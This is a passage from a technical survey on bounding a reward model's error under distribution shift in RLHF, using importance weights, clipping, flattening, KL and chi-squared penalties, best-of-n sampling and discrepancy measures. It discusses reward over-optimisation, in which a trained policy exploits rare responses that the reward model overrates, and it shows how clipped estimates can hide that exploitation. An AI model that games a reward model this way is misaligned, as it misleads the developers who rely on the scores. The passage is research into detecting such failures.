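The test can fail, as their own counterexample shows. Suppose the reference policy chooses uniformly among N responses, and the new policy halves the probability of every response but one and gives the remaining probability to that one. A sample of n responses from the reference policy, with n much smaller than N, will usually miss the favoured response. Every weight in the sample is then one half, so the heaviest response has 1/n of the total weight and the effective sample size is n.

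However, the average weight is also one half instead of 1, which shows that half of P is missing. Developers who can calculate exact ratios should always check this average. Many users of importance sampling can't, because they know the weights only up to a constant factor. An average near 1 doesn't prove that nothing is missing, because a few extra copies of one heavy response can make up for the absence of others.

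### The price of smaller weights

Most remedies replace w with a less variable weight u. Theorem 4 of Cortes and colleagues applies to any positive u, and its bound is the sum of a bias, |E_Q[(w − u)L]|, and a term proportional to the root mean square of uL. For an upper limit on a loss between 0 and 1, the inequality that removed M gives a simpler version. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_P[L] ≤ L̂_u + E_Q[max(w − u, 0)] + √(2 · E_Q[u²] · log(1/δ) / n).

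The middle term allows for bias. It is the most that changing the weights could have lowered the error, and it equals E_P[max(1 − u/w, 0)], the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 over the new policy's responses. Developers can therefore estimate it accurately from a few thousand unlabelled samples, however large the weights are.

The next table applies this bound to the squared reward error in the four-response example, whose true value is 0.148.

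| Weights | Weight of response 4 | Second moment | Expected estimate | Allowance for bias | Limit, 100 responses | Limit, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 40 | 17.2 | 0.148 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Clipped at 10 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.040 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Averaged over responses 3 and 4 | 7 | 5.1 | 0.032 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
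| Relative, α = 0.1 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 0.032 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

With 100 responses, the exact weights give a vacuous limit, while all four substitutes give an informative one. With 10,000 responses, the exact weights give the best limit. In every row below the first, the estimate is between about a sixth and a quarter of the true error, so a developer who quotes it without the allowance will seriously understate the reward model's error.

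### Clipping

Clipping replaces w with min(w, c) for some cap c. In the example, a cap of 10 affects only response 4, the one that the new policy exploits, and reduces the estimated squared error from 0.148 to 0.040.

The direction of this bias depends on what one is estimating. *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 100 actions, in which the logging policy chooses action 50 in 95% of cases. The expected reward falls steadily from 0.1 for action 1 to 0.001 for action 100. A policy that always chooses action 1 has a weight of 1,980 whenever that action appears in the log. With a cap of 100, its estimated reward is about 0.005 instead of 0.1. The estimate for action 50 is 0.051, so a learner that maximises the clipped estimate will choose action 50, the logging policy's most frequent action.

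Clipping an estimate of reward thus penalises policies that move far from the data, which is at least cautious. Clipping an estimate of the reward model's error favours such policies, because it reduces the weight of the responses on which errors would count most. Aouali and colleagues also point out that a clipped weight has zero gradient above the cap. If a developer trained a policy to keep the clipped error low, then once an overrated response's weight had passed c, the policy could keep raising that response's probability without adding to the clipped error.

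The allowance corrects for this. When the weights are clipped, adding the allowance has the same effect on average as subtracting 1 from each loss before weighting and adding 1 afterwards, as Swaminathan and Joachims do.

A good cap c rises with the sample size n. The second moment of the clipped weights is at most c, so the sampling term is at most √(2c · log(1/δ) / n) even if d2 is infinite, while the allowance tends to zero as c grows. In the third row of the log-normal table, the best cap is around 5 million. It reduces the number of responses needed for a limit within 0.1 of the estimate from 39 billion to about 600 million, which is still too many to be practical.

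Cortes and colleagues tested capping on their classification task with a ratio of 0.75. Capping made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Averaging worked better. They sorted the training points by weight, divided them into groups and gave every point its group's average weight. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation, and the classifier learned faster than with the exact weights. Averaging preserves the total weight, but it can still hide an error concentrated in one response, as the table shows for responses 3 and 4.

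### Flattening

Flattening raises each weight w to a power η between 0 and 1. Setting η = 1 gives the exact weights, and η = 0 makes every response count equally. Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights when they refit a reward model. Unlike clipping, flattening with η > 0 preserves the order of the weights and keeps the gradient nonzero everywhere.

If log w is normal, the second moment of the flattened weights is exp(η(2η − 1)s²). At η = 0.5 this is 1 however far the policy has moved. The same holds for any distribution of w, because the second moment of √w is the average of w, which is 1. But the average flattened weight is below 1. In the third row of the log-normal table it is only 0.105, so the raw estimate would be far too low for almost any loss.

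Dividing by the average weight makes the effect of flattening easier to understand. The rescaled weights are the exact weights for a different policy, whose probabilities are proportional to

π₀(y | x)^(1−η) · π(y | x)^η

when there is only one prompt. This policy lies between the reference policy and the new one. In the four-response example with η = 0.5, it produces response 4 about 9% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference policy and 40% for the new policy. In the third row of the log-normal table, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 2.25 instead of 9, and its d2 is 90 instead of 66 million. Flattening therefore gives a much more reliable estimate, but of the reward model's error under a policy that nobody intends to deploy.

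Aouali and colleagues compare flattening with another correction, which raises only the denominator to a power and uses π/π₀^α. This weight is linear in π, which makes PAC-Bayes bounds easier to derive, and their bound holds for every policy at once without a limit on the weights. For losses of at most 1 in absolute value, the bias is at most

E_P[1 − π₀(y | x)^(1−α)].

Raising only the reference policy's probability to the power α works when there are a few hundred possible actions, but not for long responses. If a response has probability 10⁻⁶⁰ under the reference policy, even α = 0.99 divides its weight by about 4, and α = 0.9 divides it by a million. Flattening avoids this problem because it depends only on the ratio of the response's probabilities under the two policies, not on how small they are.

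### Weights against a mixture

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, compare P with a mixture that already contains some of P. The relative weight is

w_α = P / (αP + (1 − α)Q) = w / (αw + 1 − α),

which never exceeds 1/α. If all the data come from Q, using w_α in place of w works like a smooth form of clipping. With α = 0.1, response 4 has a weight of 8.2, and the estimated squared error is 0.032.

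If the data do come from the mixture, however, w_α is the exact weight and there is no bias. In the four-response example, if the developers replace 1,000 of their 10,000 labelled responses with responses from the new policy, the second moment falls from 17.2 to 4.3 and the width falls from 0.10 to 0.05. More generally, the second moment is at most 1/α for any policy, so the effective sample size is at least αn, the number of new responses. The old responses add to this when the policies are similar. They add almost nothing when the weights are very large, and the developers would then lose little by estimating the error from the new responses alone.

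Developers get this benefit only if they divide by the mixture's probability for every response, whichever policy wrote it. If they used the method of He and colleagues and divided by each response's probability under its own source policy, the old responses would keep their weights of up to 40 and the average second moment would be 15.6. Elvira and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, without normalisation, mixture weights always perform better than source-by-source weights. Mixture weights require the probability of every response under every source policy, which takes extra computation but no extra labels.

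### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Self-normalisation divides the weighted total of the losses by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

L̂_SN = Σ w_i L_i / Σ w_i.

The result is a weighted average of the observed losses, so it can't fall outside their range. The table gives typical estimates of the average overestimate in the four-response example with 100 responses. The true value is 0.282.

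| Copies of response 4 | Probability | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The self-normalised estimates are less spread out, but they are biased. Over all possible samples of 100 responses, they average about 0.23. The bias typically shrinks like 1/n, faster than the random error, so it matters mainly in small samples. With 10,000 responses, self-normalisation reduces the typical error in this example from 0.024 to 0.013.

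Cortes and colleagues show that the normalised and ordinary weights become close as n grows, if d2 is finite. Metelli and colleagues' bound for the self-normalised estimate depends on d2 in a similar way to their bound for the ordinary estimate. The self-normalised estimate therefore still needs a large sample when d2 is large.

Self-normalisation removes a warning sign that the sample misses part of P. If a sample misses 70% of P, the average weight, which is also the plain estimate of a loss that is 1 everywhere, will usually be well below 1. Self-normalisation scales the remaining 30% up to 100%, which assumes that the reward model is as accurate on the missing responses as on the observed ones. That assumption is dangerous in RLHF because the missing responses may be the ones the reward model overrates.

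Theorem 1.2 of Chatterjee and Diaconis shows that when the sample is smaller than exp(KL) by a large enough factor, there is a loss, equal to 1 on the responses with the largest weights and 0 elsewhere, whose self-normalised estimate is almost always exactly zero. For the third row of the log-normal table, suppose the reward model's loss is 1 on the 43% of the new policy's responses with the largest weights and 0 on the rest. In 95% of samples of 10,000 reference responses, none of the responses with loss 1 would appear, so both the plain and the self-normalised estimates would be zero.

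### When the ratio is unknown

So far the weights have been exact, as they are when developers can run both the reference policy and the new one. When the responses came from several known policies, developers can still compute mixture weights using only the policies' probabilities and their shares of the data, even if nobody recorded which policy wrote each response.

If the sources are unknown, developers have to estimate the ratio w from samples. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) do this without estimating P or Q separately. They model w as a weighted sum of simple non-negative functions and choose the coefficients that maximise the average of log ŵ over samples from P, subject to ŵ averaging 1 over samples from Q. They choose the functions by cross-validation, splitting only the samples from P. This is convenient in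 RLHF, where developers can generate as many samples from P as they like.

Their convergence theory assumes that the true ratio lies between two positive constants. Yamada and colleagues find that, for a related method based on least squares, the rate of convergence depends on the largest value of the ratio, so they estimate the relative ratio instead. The relative ratio is easier to estimate, but if the labelled data contain no responses from the new policy, using it brings back the bias of the smooth clipping described above. A sample from Q also provides very little information about how rare its missing responses are. In the third row of the log-normal table, an estimator with 10,000 responses could not distinguish a response that Q produces once in a million attempts from one that Q produces once in a billion, unless it made strong assumptions about how the ratio varies.

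Errors in the estimated weights affect the upper limit through the allowance E_Q[max(w − ŵ, 0)], which developers can no longer calculate because they do not know w. If they use the estimated weights for training, the errors also change the fitted model. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) bounds this effect for kernel methods, which predict by measuring similarity to the training points. The loss on any input changes by at most an amount proportional to the total difference between the estimated and correct normalised weights, and inversely proportional to the strength of regularisation. The theorem does not cover neural reward models, for which a small change in the importance weights could in principle lead training to a quite different solution.

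## How policy optimisation sets the density ratio

The size of the importance weights depends largely on how developers optimise the policy. Some methods cap the density ratio automatically, while others allow a d2 so large that the bounds become useless.

### Training with a KL penalty

RLHF usually maximises the average score minus a penalty,

E_P[r̂] − β · KL(P‖Q).

For any policy, this objective equals the average of β log Z(x) over prompts, minus β times the policy's KL divergence from

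π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy's responses to prompt x. That divergence is zero only when the policy is π* itself, so π* is the optimum. If prompts have the same distribution under P and Q, its weights are

w = exp(r̂/β) / Z(x).

If r̂ lies between 0 and 1, then Z is at least 1 and w is at most exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.05. For any prompt, the largest weight is at most K = exp(1/β) times the smallest, and the weights average 1, so d2 has a smaller upper bound of (K + 1)²/(4K). This bound is 2.4 at β = 0.5 and 1.2 × 10⁸ at β = 0.05. To reach the second value, the reward model would have to give a score of 1 to about one reference response in 5 × 10⁸ and 0 to the rest. The new policy would then produce those rare responses half the time.

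Weights are large only when high scores are rare and β is small. If a fraction p of the reference policy's responses share the top score, Z is at least p times the largest value of exp(r̂/β), so no weight can exceed 1/p. The new policy in the four-response example is the exact optimum for scores of 0.02, 0.36, 0.57 and 1 with β = 0.174. In this example, exp(1/β) is about 310 and 1/p is 100, while the largest weight is 40.

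Tang and colleagues must assume that d2 is finite. The optimum under an exact penalty meets this condition whenever r̂ is bounded, but the clipped penalty in their analysis constrains d2 much less. Suppose that one response has probability 10⁻¹² under the reference policy and a score of 1, and every other response scores 0. With β = 0.05 and an exact penalty, the optimum produces that response about once in 2,000 samples. Clipping the log ratio at τ = 10 caps the penalty for any response at 0.5, so the best policy under the clipped objective produces the rare response almost every time, with a weight of about 10¹².

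### How data limit the temperature

The parameter β acts as a temperature, because lowering it concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring responses. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, ask how low it can go when the reward model has learned from limited data. They start from the fact that a reward model's squared error under the optimum for the true reward r is proportional to

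E_Q[exp(r/β) · (r̂ − r)²].

This is the reweighting identity with exponential weights. Judging a reward model by the policy it produces is therefore a prediction problem in which errors on high-reward inputs count exponentially more. Since r is unknown, each example's weight uses either its noisy label or the score of a preliminary reward model instead.

Their model is far simpler than a language model. Each input represents a prompt and response together as a vector of independent standard normal variables. The true reward is a polynomial function of the input's projection onto a single hidden direction, and this polynomial has a maximum value. The labels are numerical rewards with bounded noise, not preferences. The reward model is a two-layer network whose layers are trained one after the other. The policy is the exact KL-regularised optimum, except that it excludes inputs far from the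 centre.

In this setting the weights grow much more slowly than exp(1/β). If the reward has a single rounded peak, like the top of a parabola, inputs close to the peak are not especially rare. Their formula for Z then implies that the largest weight grows like 1/√β at low temperatures. Reducing β tenfold therefore multiplies the largest weight by about 3, whereas exp(1/β) grows by a factor of 66 million when β falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

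Learning at a low temperature still requires many labels. Higuchi and colleagues give an upper bound on how far the learned policy's true reward falls short of that of a target policy at a chosen temperature. The bound has one term for the difference between the two temperatures, one for the excluded inputs and one for learning errors. With label weights and a parabolic peak, the finite-sample part of the learning term is proportional to β^(−1.375) · T^(−1/4), where T is the number of labels used to fit the second layer. Halving β without increasing this part would require about 45 times as many labels. With weights from a preliminary reward model, the worst-case factor is 2^(4+k), where k is the number of dimensions on which the true reward or the network depends, or about 16,000 for k = 10.

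A temperature is admissible if the upper bound on the learning term is below a chosen tolerance. Higuchi and colleagues recommend the admissible temperature that minimises the other two terms. More labels or a more accurate first layer widens the admissible range. The learning term also contains a coverage factor, which measures density ratios along a path from the target policy to the learned one. Higuchi and colleagues assume an upper bound on this factor instead of estimating it, so developers can't use the theorem to choose β for a real model. The theorem still explains why a temperature that is safe with a large preference dataset may be too low with a small one.

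### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The weight w is at most n for any reward model, because a response with probability q under the reference policy appears among the n draws with probability at most nq, and the method can only return a response it has drawn.

If there are no ties, we can also calculate d2. Let F be the fraction of reference responses that score below a given response. For responses from the reference policy, F is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent uniform values has density nF^(n−1), which is therefore the weight, and

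d2 = ∫₀¹ n² F^(2n−2) dF = n² / (2n − 1).

Ties broken at random can only lower this value. The KL divergence, again without ties, is log n − (n − 1)/n. The next table compares d2 with its value in the log-normal model at the same KL divergence. The last column gives the width of the bound without M for one fixed policy, with 10,000 scored reference responses and δ = 0.05.

| n | KL(P‖Q) | d2 | d2 in log-normal model | Width |
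|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 39 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 32 | 570 | 0.14 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 128 | 8,900 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 500 | 140,000 | 0.55 |

For large n, d2 is about n/2, while the KL divergence grows only as log n. Best-of-n therefore keeps d2 within a small factor of its minimum, exp(KL), whereas under the log-normal model d2 is the square of exp(KL). Under the bounds, two policies with the same reported KL divergence can need very different amounts of data, with best-of-n needing less.

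### What a KL limit allows

The limit on w for KL-regularised training applies to the exact optimum, which real training runs may not reach. If a partly trained policy beats the reference policy on the penalised objective, β times its KL divergence from the reference is at most its gain in average score. With scores between 0 and 1, this guarantees only that the KL divergence is at most 1/β.

Such a limit does not control d2. If a policy gives the earlier response, which has reference probability 10⁻¹², 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, its KL divergence is about 2.4 but its d2 is about 10¹⁰. Clipping the weights works well here for a loss between 0 and 1, because the policy has changed only a tenth of its behaviour and the allowance for bias is therefore at most 0.10.

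That argument fails if the reward model's error is unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Theorem 1 shows that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

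The proof raises the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses add at least about c to the average score, because each scores more than t. The KL cost tends to zero as t grows, because the responses are not exponentially rare under the reference policy. For example, if the chance of a score above t is t⁻³ under the reference policy and c = 10, the KL cost is at most (10/t) ln(10t²).

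| Threshold t | Probability above t, reference policy | Probability above t, new policy | Rise in average score | KL(P‖Q) | d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 15 | 1.1 | 10⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

The KL divergence approaches zero while d2 grows without limit. If the high scores are all errors, the new policy is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. Under somewhat stronger conditions, they also show that keeping only responses above a score threshold fails in the same way as the threshold rises. The limit on w in best-of-n sampling therefore doesn't guarantee that the selected responses are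 better.

Their results are more encouraging when the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other. If the true reward has no upper limit, the optimum's average true reward then grows without limit as β falls. Independence matters, however. In one of their examples, the true reward is a standard normal variable. The reward model has normal errors with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly right otherwise. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, but the highest scores come almost entirely from large errors, so strong selection never pushes the average true reward much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

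Two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have been tested for heavy tails. Their scores mostly looked light-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses written by a language model were close to normally distributed, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. In a search for very high-scoring strings, the best one found had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the language model. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the language model and gain less than 0.03 in average score, but its d2 would be about 10⁵⁷⁸. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it doesn't rule out rarer and larger errors.

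Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the effect, but bounding can introduce other errors. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

### Penalising the second moment

Developers can instead penalise d2 itself or, equivalently, the chi-squared divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose this as a general remedy for over-optimisation. (Their "coverage coefficient" is d2, not its square root.) With a convenient scaling of β, the objective is

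E_P[r̂] − (β/2) · d2.

The chi-squared penalty for slightly raising a response's probability is proportional to w, whereas the KL penalty is proportional to 1 + log w. At a weight of 10¹¹, as in the 10% example, the chi-squared penalty is 10¹¹β and the KL penalty is only about 26β, so a gain of 1 in score outweighs the KL penalty if β is below about 0.04.

Setting the marginal gain equal to the marginal cost gives the optimal weights,

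w = max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β),

where λ makes them average 1 for each prompt. The weights rise linearly with the score instead of exponentially. If r̂ lies between 0 and 1, no weight exceeds 1 + 1/β, which is 21 at β = 0.05. Even a policy that has not reached the optimum has d2 ≤ 1 + 2/β, or 41, provided that it beats the reference policy on this objective.

The penalty also follows naturally from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Let s be the reward model's root mean squared error under Q. Since s√d2 is never more than (β/2) · d2 + s²/(2β),

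E_P[r] ≥ E_P[r̂] − (β/2) · d2 − s²/(2β)

for every policy. The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised score maximises a lower limit on the true reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues call this pessimism, because the method marks a policy down where the data leave its reward uncertain. They use the idea to prove guarantees on the final policy's true reward.

The next table compares the two penalties in the four-response example, using the scores given earlier. The β for the chi-squared penalty is chosen so that both penalties give the same average score, 0.645.

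| Penalty | Probabilities of responses 1 to 4 | KL(P‖Q) | d2 | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 0.282 |
| Chi-squared | 0, 0.10, 0.68, 0.22 | 2.0 | 10.1 | 0.206 |

The chi-squared penalty moves probability from response 4 to response 3, which scores lower but is nine times as common in the data. The resulting policy is further from the reference policy in KL divergence but has a smaller d2, and its average score is less inflated.

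It also never produces response 1, which is a problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using the relation r̂ = β log w plus a constant for each prompt. A chi-squared penalty alone allows no such relation, because a weight of zero doesn't determine a response's score. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty, which keeps all the probabilities positive. The relation becomes r̂ = β(w + log w) plus a constant. Their method, χPO, substitutes this into DPO's loss and clips the resulting reward differences. The largest weight at the optimum is still of order 1 + 1/β.

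The penalty makes the tail of the reward model's error much harder to exploit, though it does not limit the tail itself. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the rise in average score is at most √(d2 − 1) times the standard deviation of the scores under the reference policy. In the heavy-tailed example the variance is 0.75, so any policy that raises the average score by 15 must have a d2 of at least 301. If the variance is infinite, the bound no longer limits the rise.

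For language models, the main drawback is that a small d2 lets the policy move very little. Since exp(KL) never exceeds d2, limiting d2 to 41 keeps the KL divergence to at most about 3.7. In the repeated training experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the KL divergence exceeded 200. A chi-squared penalty strict enough to keep the bounds informative would have stopped the policy long before that point.

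### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Developers sometimes train in rounds and reset the reference policy for the KL penalty to the latest policy at the start of each round. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can help. The theory assumes the reward is known, so it covers the difficulty of optimisation but not errors in a reward model.

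They also measure coverage in the opposite direction, by averaging over prompts the reciprocal of the probability that the current policy gives an optimal response. A related inequality uses the largest ratio of an optimal policy's probability to the current policy's. Both put the current policy in the denominator, whereas w = P/Q has it in the numerator. Their measure is high when the policy has stopped producing the best responses, while d2 is high when the policy favours responses that are rare in the preference data.

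Their measure and d2 can move independently or in opposite directions. If a policy cuts the probability of the only optimal response from 1/6 to one in a million and scales up the rest, their measure rises from 6 to a million, but d2 is only 1.2. In the 10% example, if the rare response is optimal, their measure falls from 10¹² to 10 while d2 rises to 10¹⁰.

The measures agree when the original model is in the denominator and the policy under study gives only optimal responses. If those responses have total probability p under the reference policy, any policy that always gives one of them has a d2 of at least 1/p. So when optimal responses are rare, large weights are unavoidable whichever optimisation method the developers use.

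In coverage collapse, the probability of optimal responses falls sharply during training even though the average reward rises. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case with one prompt, where the original model gives an optimal response with probability at least 1/6. They train the policy with REINFORCE, a basic method that repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most increases the objective. A policy that ends within ε of the best possible reward first passes through a stage where the optimal response has a probability exponentially small in 1/√ε. Progress then almost stops, because a response the policy rarely gives has little effect on the gradient. A KL penalty for diverging from the original model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is too weak to stop the collapse.

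With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round, which keeps each step small and makes it easier to optimise, and the small improvements accumulate. If the developers solve each round exactly, the policy after t rounds is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(t · r(x, y)/β).

A single round with β/t in place of β would produce the same policy. The same algebra applies to a learned reward r̂. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, no response becomes more than 7.4 times as likely in one round. After ten rounds, the limit on w relative to the original policy is exp(20), or about 5 × 10⁸, the same limit as for one round at β = 0.05.

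Resets therefore make optimisation easier without making the reward model more reliable. The KL divergence in the latest round may be small while d2 relative to the preference data is very large. The ratios in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, can also understate the shift from the preference data, because they compare the policy with the one that generated the latest batch of responses. The bounds require the ratio to the policy that generated the labelled responses. If developers also collect new comparisons at each reset and refit the reward model to them, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the training distribution moves with the policy and the weights no longer compound in this way.

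## Measuring shift through the reward class

A density ratio reflects every change in what the policy writes, whether or not it affects the reward. Suppose training makes the policy open each answer with a greeting that the reference policy uses once in a billion responses. The weights are then about a billion, and so is d2. If neither the true reward nor any candidate reward model depends on the greeting, the shift does no harm. But the weights depend only on the two policies, so they would be just as large if the greeting caused the reward model to score answers wrongly.

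### The largest ratio of errors

Another way to measure the shift is to compare the errors themselves. Let R be a class of candidate reward models that contains the true reward r, and define

C(R) = max over r̂ in R of E_P[(r̂ − r)²] / E_Q[(r̂ − r)²].

This is the largest factor by which the shift can multiply a candidate's mean squared error. It never exceeds the maximum weight M, because the reweighting identity gives

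E_P[(r̂ − r)²] = E_Q[w(r̂ − r)²] ≤ M · E_Q[(r̂ − r)²].

It can be far smaller than M if no candidate's errors are concentrated on the heavily weighted responses. It is infinite if some candidate agrees with r on everything the reference policy writes but disagrees on something only the new policy writes.

The gap in average reward is at most √C(R) times the root mean squared error under Q, so √C(R) can replace the coverage coefficient √d2. For a very flexible class, C(R) equals M. In the four-response example, √M is 6.3 and √d2 is 4.15, so the older √d2 bound is tighter for such a class.

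Researchers in offline reinforcement learning make a similar comparison for classes of models that predict how an environment behaves. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) credits Uehara and Sun with showing that the class-based coefficient is no larger than the density-ratio coefficient when the class contains the true model. The paper also replaces the worst model in the class with an average over a Bayesian posterior, which never increases the coefficient.

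### Rewards that are linear in features

Suppose that a single feature φ takes the values 1, 0.8, 1.2 and 1 on the four responses, and that the true reward and every candidate are multiples of it. The error r̂ − r is then also a multiple of φ. The multiple cancels from the ratio, which is the same for every candidate:

C(R) = E_P[φ²] / E_Q[φ²] = 1.06 / 0.968 ≈ 1.1.

The maximum weight M is 40, but a reward model in this class cannot be accurate on response 1 and wrong on response 4, because the two responses have the same feature value. Copies of response 1 make up 70% of the reference policy's responses, so they also test the reward model on response 4. If the squared error under Q is 0.0053, the squared error under P is at most 0.0058, whereas the bound from M alone would be 0.21.

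The coefficient rises as the class grows.

| Candidate reward models | C(R) |
|---|---|
| Multiples of the feature | 1.1 |
| Multiples of the feature plus any constant | 2.1 |
| Multiples of the feature plus a separate adjustment for response 4 | 40 |
| All functions of the response | 40 |

One extra parameter is enough to raise the coefficient to M if it lets the reward model score the rare response independently of the others.

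With several features, φ is a vector and the error is vᵀφ for some vector v. The coefficient is the largest value of

vᵀΣ_P v / vᵀΣ_Q v,

where Σ_P and Σ_Q are the averages of φφᵀ under the two distributions. Developers can estimate both matrices by sampling responses from each policy and computing their features, without labels or density ratios. They need at least as many reference responses as there are features, since otherwise some direction has no data and the estimated ratio is infinite.

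C(R) can be far smaller than the density-ratio measure d2. Suppose the features are independent standard normal variables under Q, and the new policy shifts their mean by a vector of length √18. The KL divergence is then 9 and d2 is 66 million, as in the third row of the log-normal table. For linear rewards, C(R) is 1 + 18 = 19, however many features there are. For rewards proportional to the square of the feature along the shift, C(R) is 145.

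Reward models usually end in a linear layer, so this calculation applies directly if the developers train only that layer. If they train the whole network, the features change too, and the coefficient for the final features understates the shift over the full reward class.

### A version for preference data

Preference data determine only differences in reward. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore defines its coefficient through differences, and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes out the version for prompts and responses. Let Δ be the true difference in reward between two responses minus the difference that the candidate predicts. The coefficient is the largest value over R of

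E[Δ] / √E_data[Δ²],

or zero if that is negative. In the numerator, one response comes from the policy under study and the other from a baseline policy. In the denominator, both come from the preference data. A positive numerator means that the candidate underrates the policy's improvement over the baseline. For linear rewards the worst overestimate has the same size as the worst underestimate.

In the one-feature example, with the reference policy as the baseline, the coefficient is 0.28, while the corresponding factor from density ratios, √((d2 − 1)/2), is 2.8. With 100,000 comparisons and a million candidates, the limit on maximum likelihood's overestimate of the improvement was 0.26. It falls to 0.026 if all the candidates are multiples of this feature.

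### When the true reward is outside the class

These guarantees depend on the true reward being linear in the features. Suppose this reward is 0.6 times the feature on the first three responses but zero on response 4, perhaps because response 4 cites a nonexistent source and the feature does not account for sources.

With unlimited data from Q, the multiple with the lowest squared error is 0.594. Its root mean squared error under Q is 0.060, so a coefficient of 1.1 would limit the error under P to 0.062. The actual error under P is 0.38, and the average overestimate is 0.23. The squared error is 39.6 times as large under P as under Q, which is almost the maximum weight.

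The failure can also be invisible in the data. In the 37% of 100-response samples that miss response 4, the multiple 0.6 fits perfectly, and the class-based bound then allows no error under P, but the average overestimate is 0.24. A sample that contained response 4 many times would reveal the poor fit. The sample size needed for this depends on how rare response 4 is, so checking the assumption that let the developers ignore the density ratio depends on that ratio.

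If r° is the best candidate under Q, the triangle inequality separates the two sources of error. Writing RMS for the root mean square,

RMS_P(r̂ − r) ≤ √C(R) · RMS_Q(r̂ − r°) + RMS_P(r° − r).

The first term contains C(R), the largest ratio for differences between two candidates, and shrinks with more data. The second term is the class's own error under P, and measuring it requires labels on the new policy's responses or on a large sample of rare reference responses. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.38.

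### The discrepancy distance

Domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one distribution and used on another, provides measures of shift that are added to the training error instead of multiplying it. A crude one is the L1 distance, the sum of |P − Q| over all responses. For losses between 0 and 1, the error under P exceeds the error under Q by at most this distance. The distance is 1.2 in the example, so the bound is useless, because the two errors can't differ by more than 1 anyway.

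Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replace it with the discrepancy distance. Write L_P(h, h′) for the average loss under P when h′ supplies the correct answers for h. The discrepancy is

disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in R of |L_P(h, h′) − L_Q(h, h′)|.

If the class contains the true reward r, we can take h′ = r, so the error under P exceeds the error under Q by at most disc(P, Q).

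For squared loss and linear rewards whose parameter vectors have length at most 1, the discrepancy is four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of Σ_P − Σ_Q. In the one-feature example, the discrepancy is 1.06 − 0.968 = 0.092 if the multiple lies between 0 and 1, and 0.60 if the class contains every function with values between 0 and 1. Mohri's lecture slides, *Domain Adaptation*, include a proof that for some highly flexible classes, such as those built from Gaussian kernels, the squared-loss discrepancy is zero only when P and Q are identical.

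With a squared training error of 0.0053, the additive bound based on the discrepancy allows an error of 0.098 under P, while the ratio C(R) allows only 0.0058. More preference data can reduce the training error, but the discrepancy stays at 0.092. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) discusses local discrepancies, which take the maximum over a smaller set of candidates, but notes that they cannot be estimated in standard domain adaptation.

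Theorem 8 of Mansour and colleagues allows for a misspecified class. It requires a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, such as absolute error. If h_Q and h_P are the best candidates under each distribution, the error of any candidate h is at most

L_P(h_P, r) + L_Q(h, h_Q) + disc(P, Q) + L_Q(h_Q, h_P).

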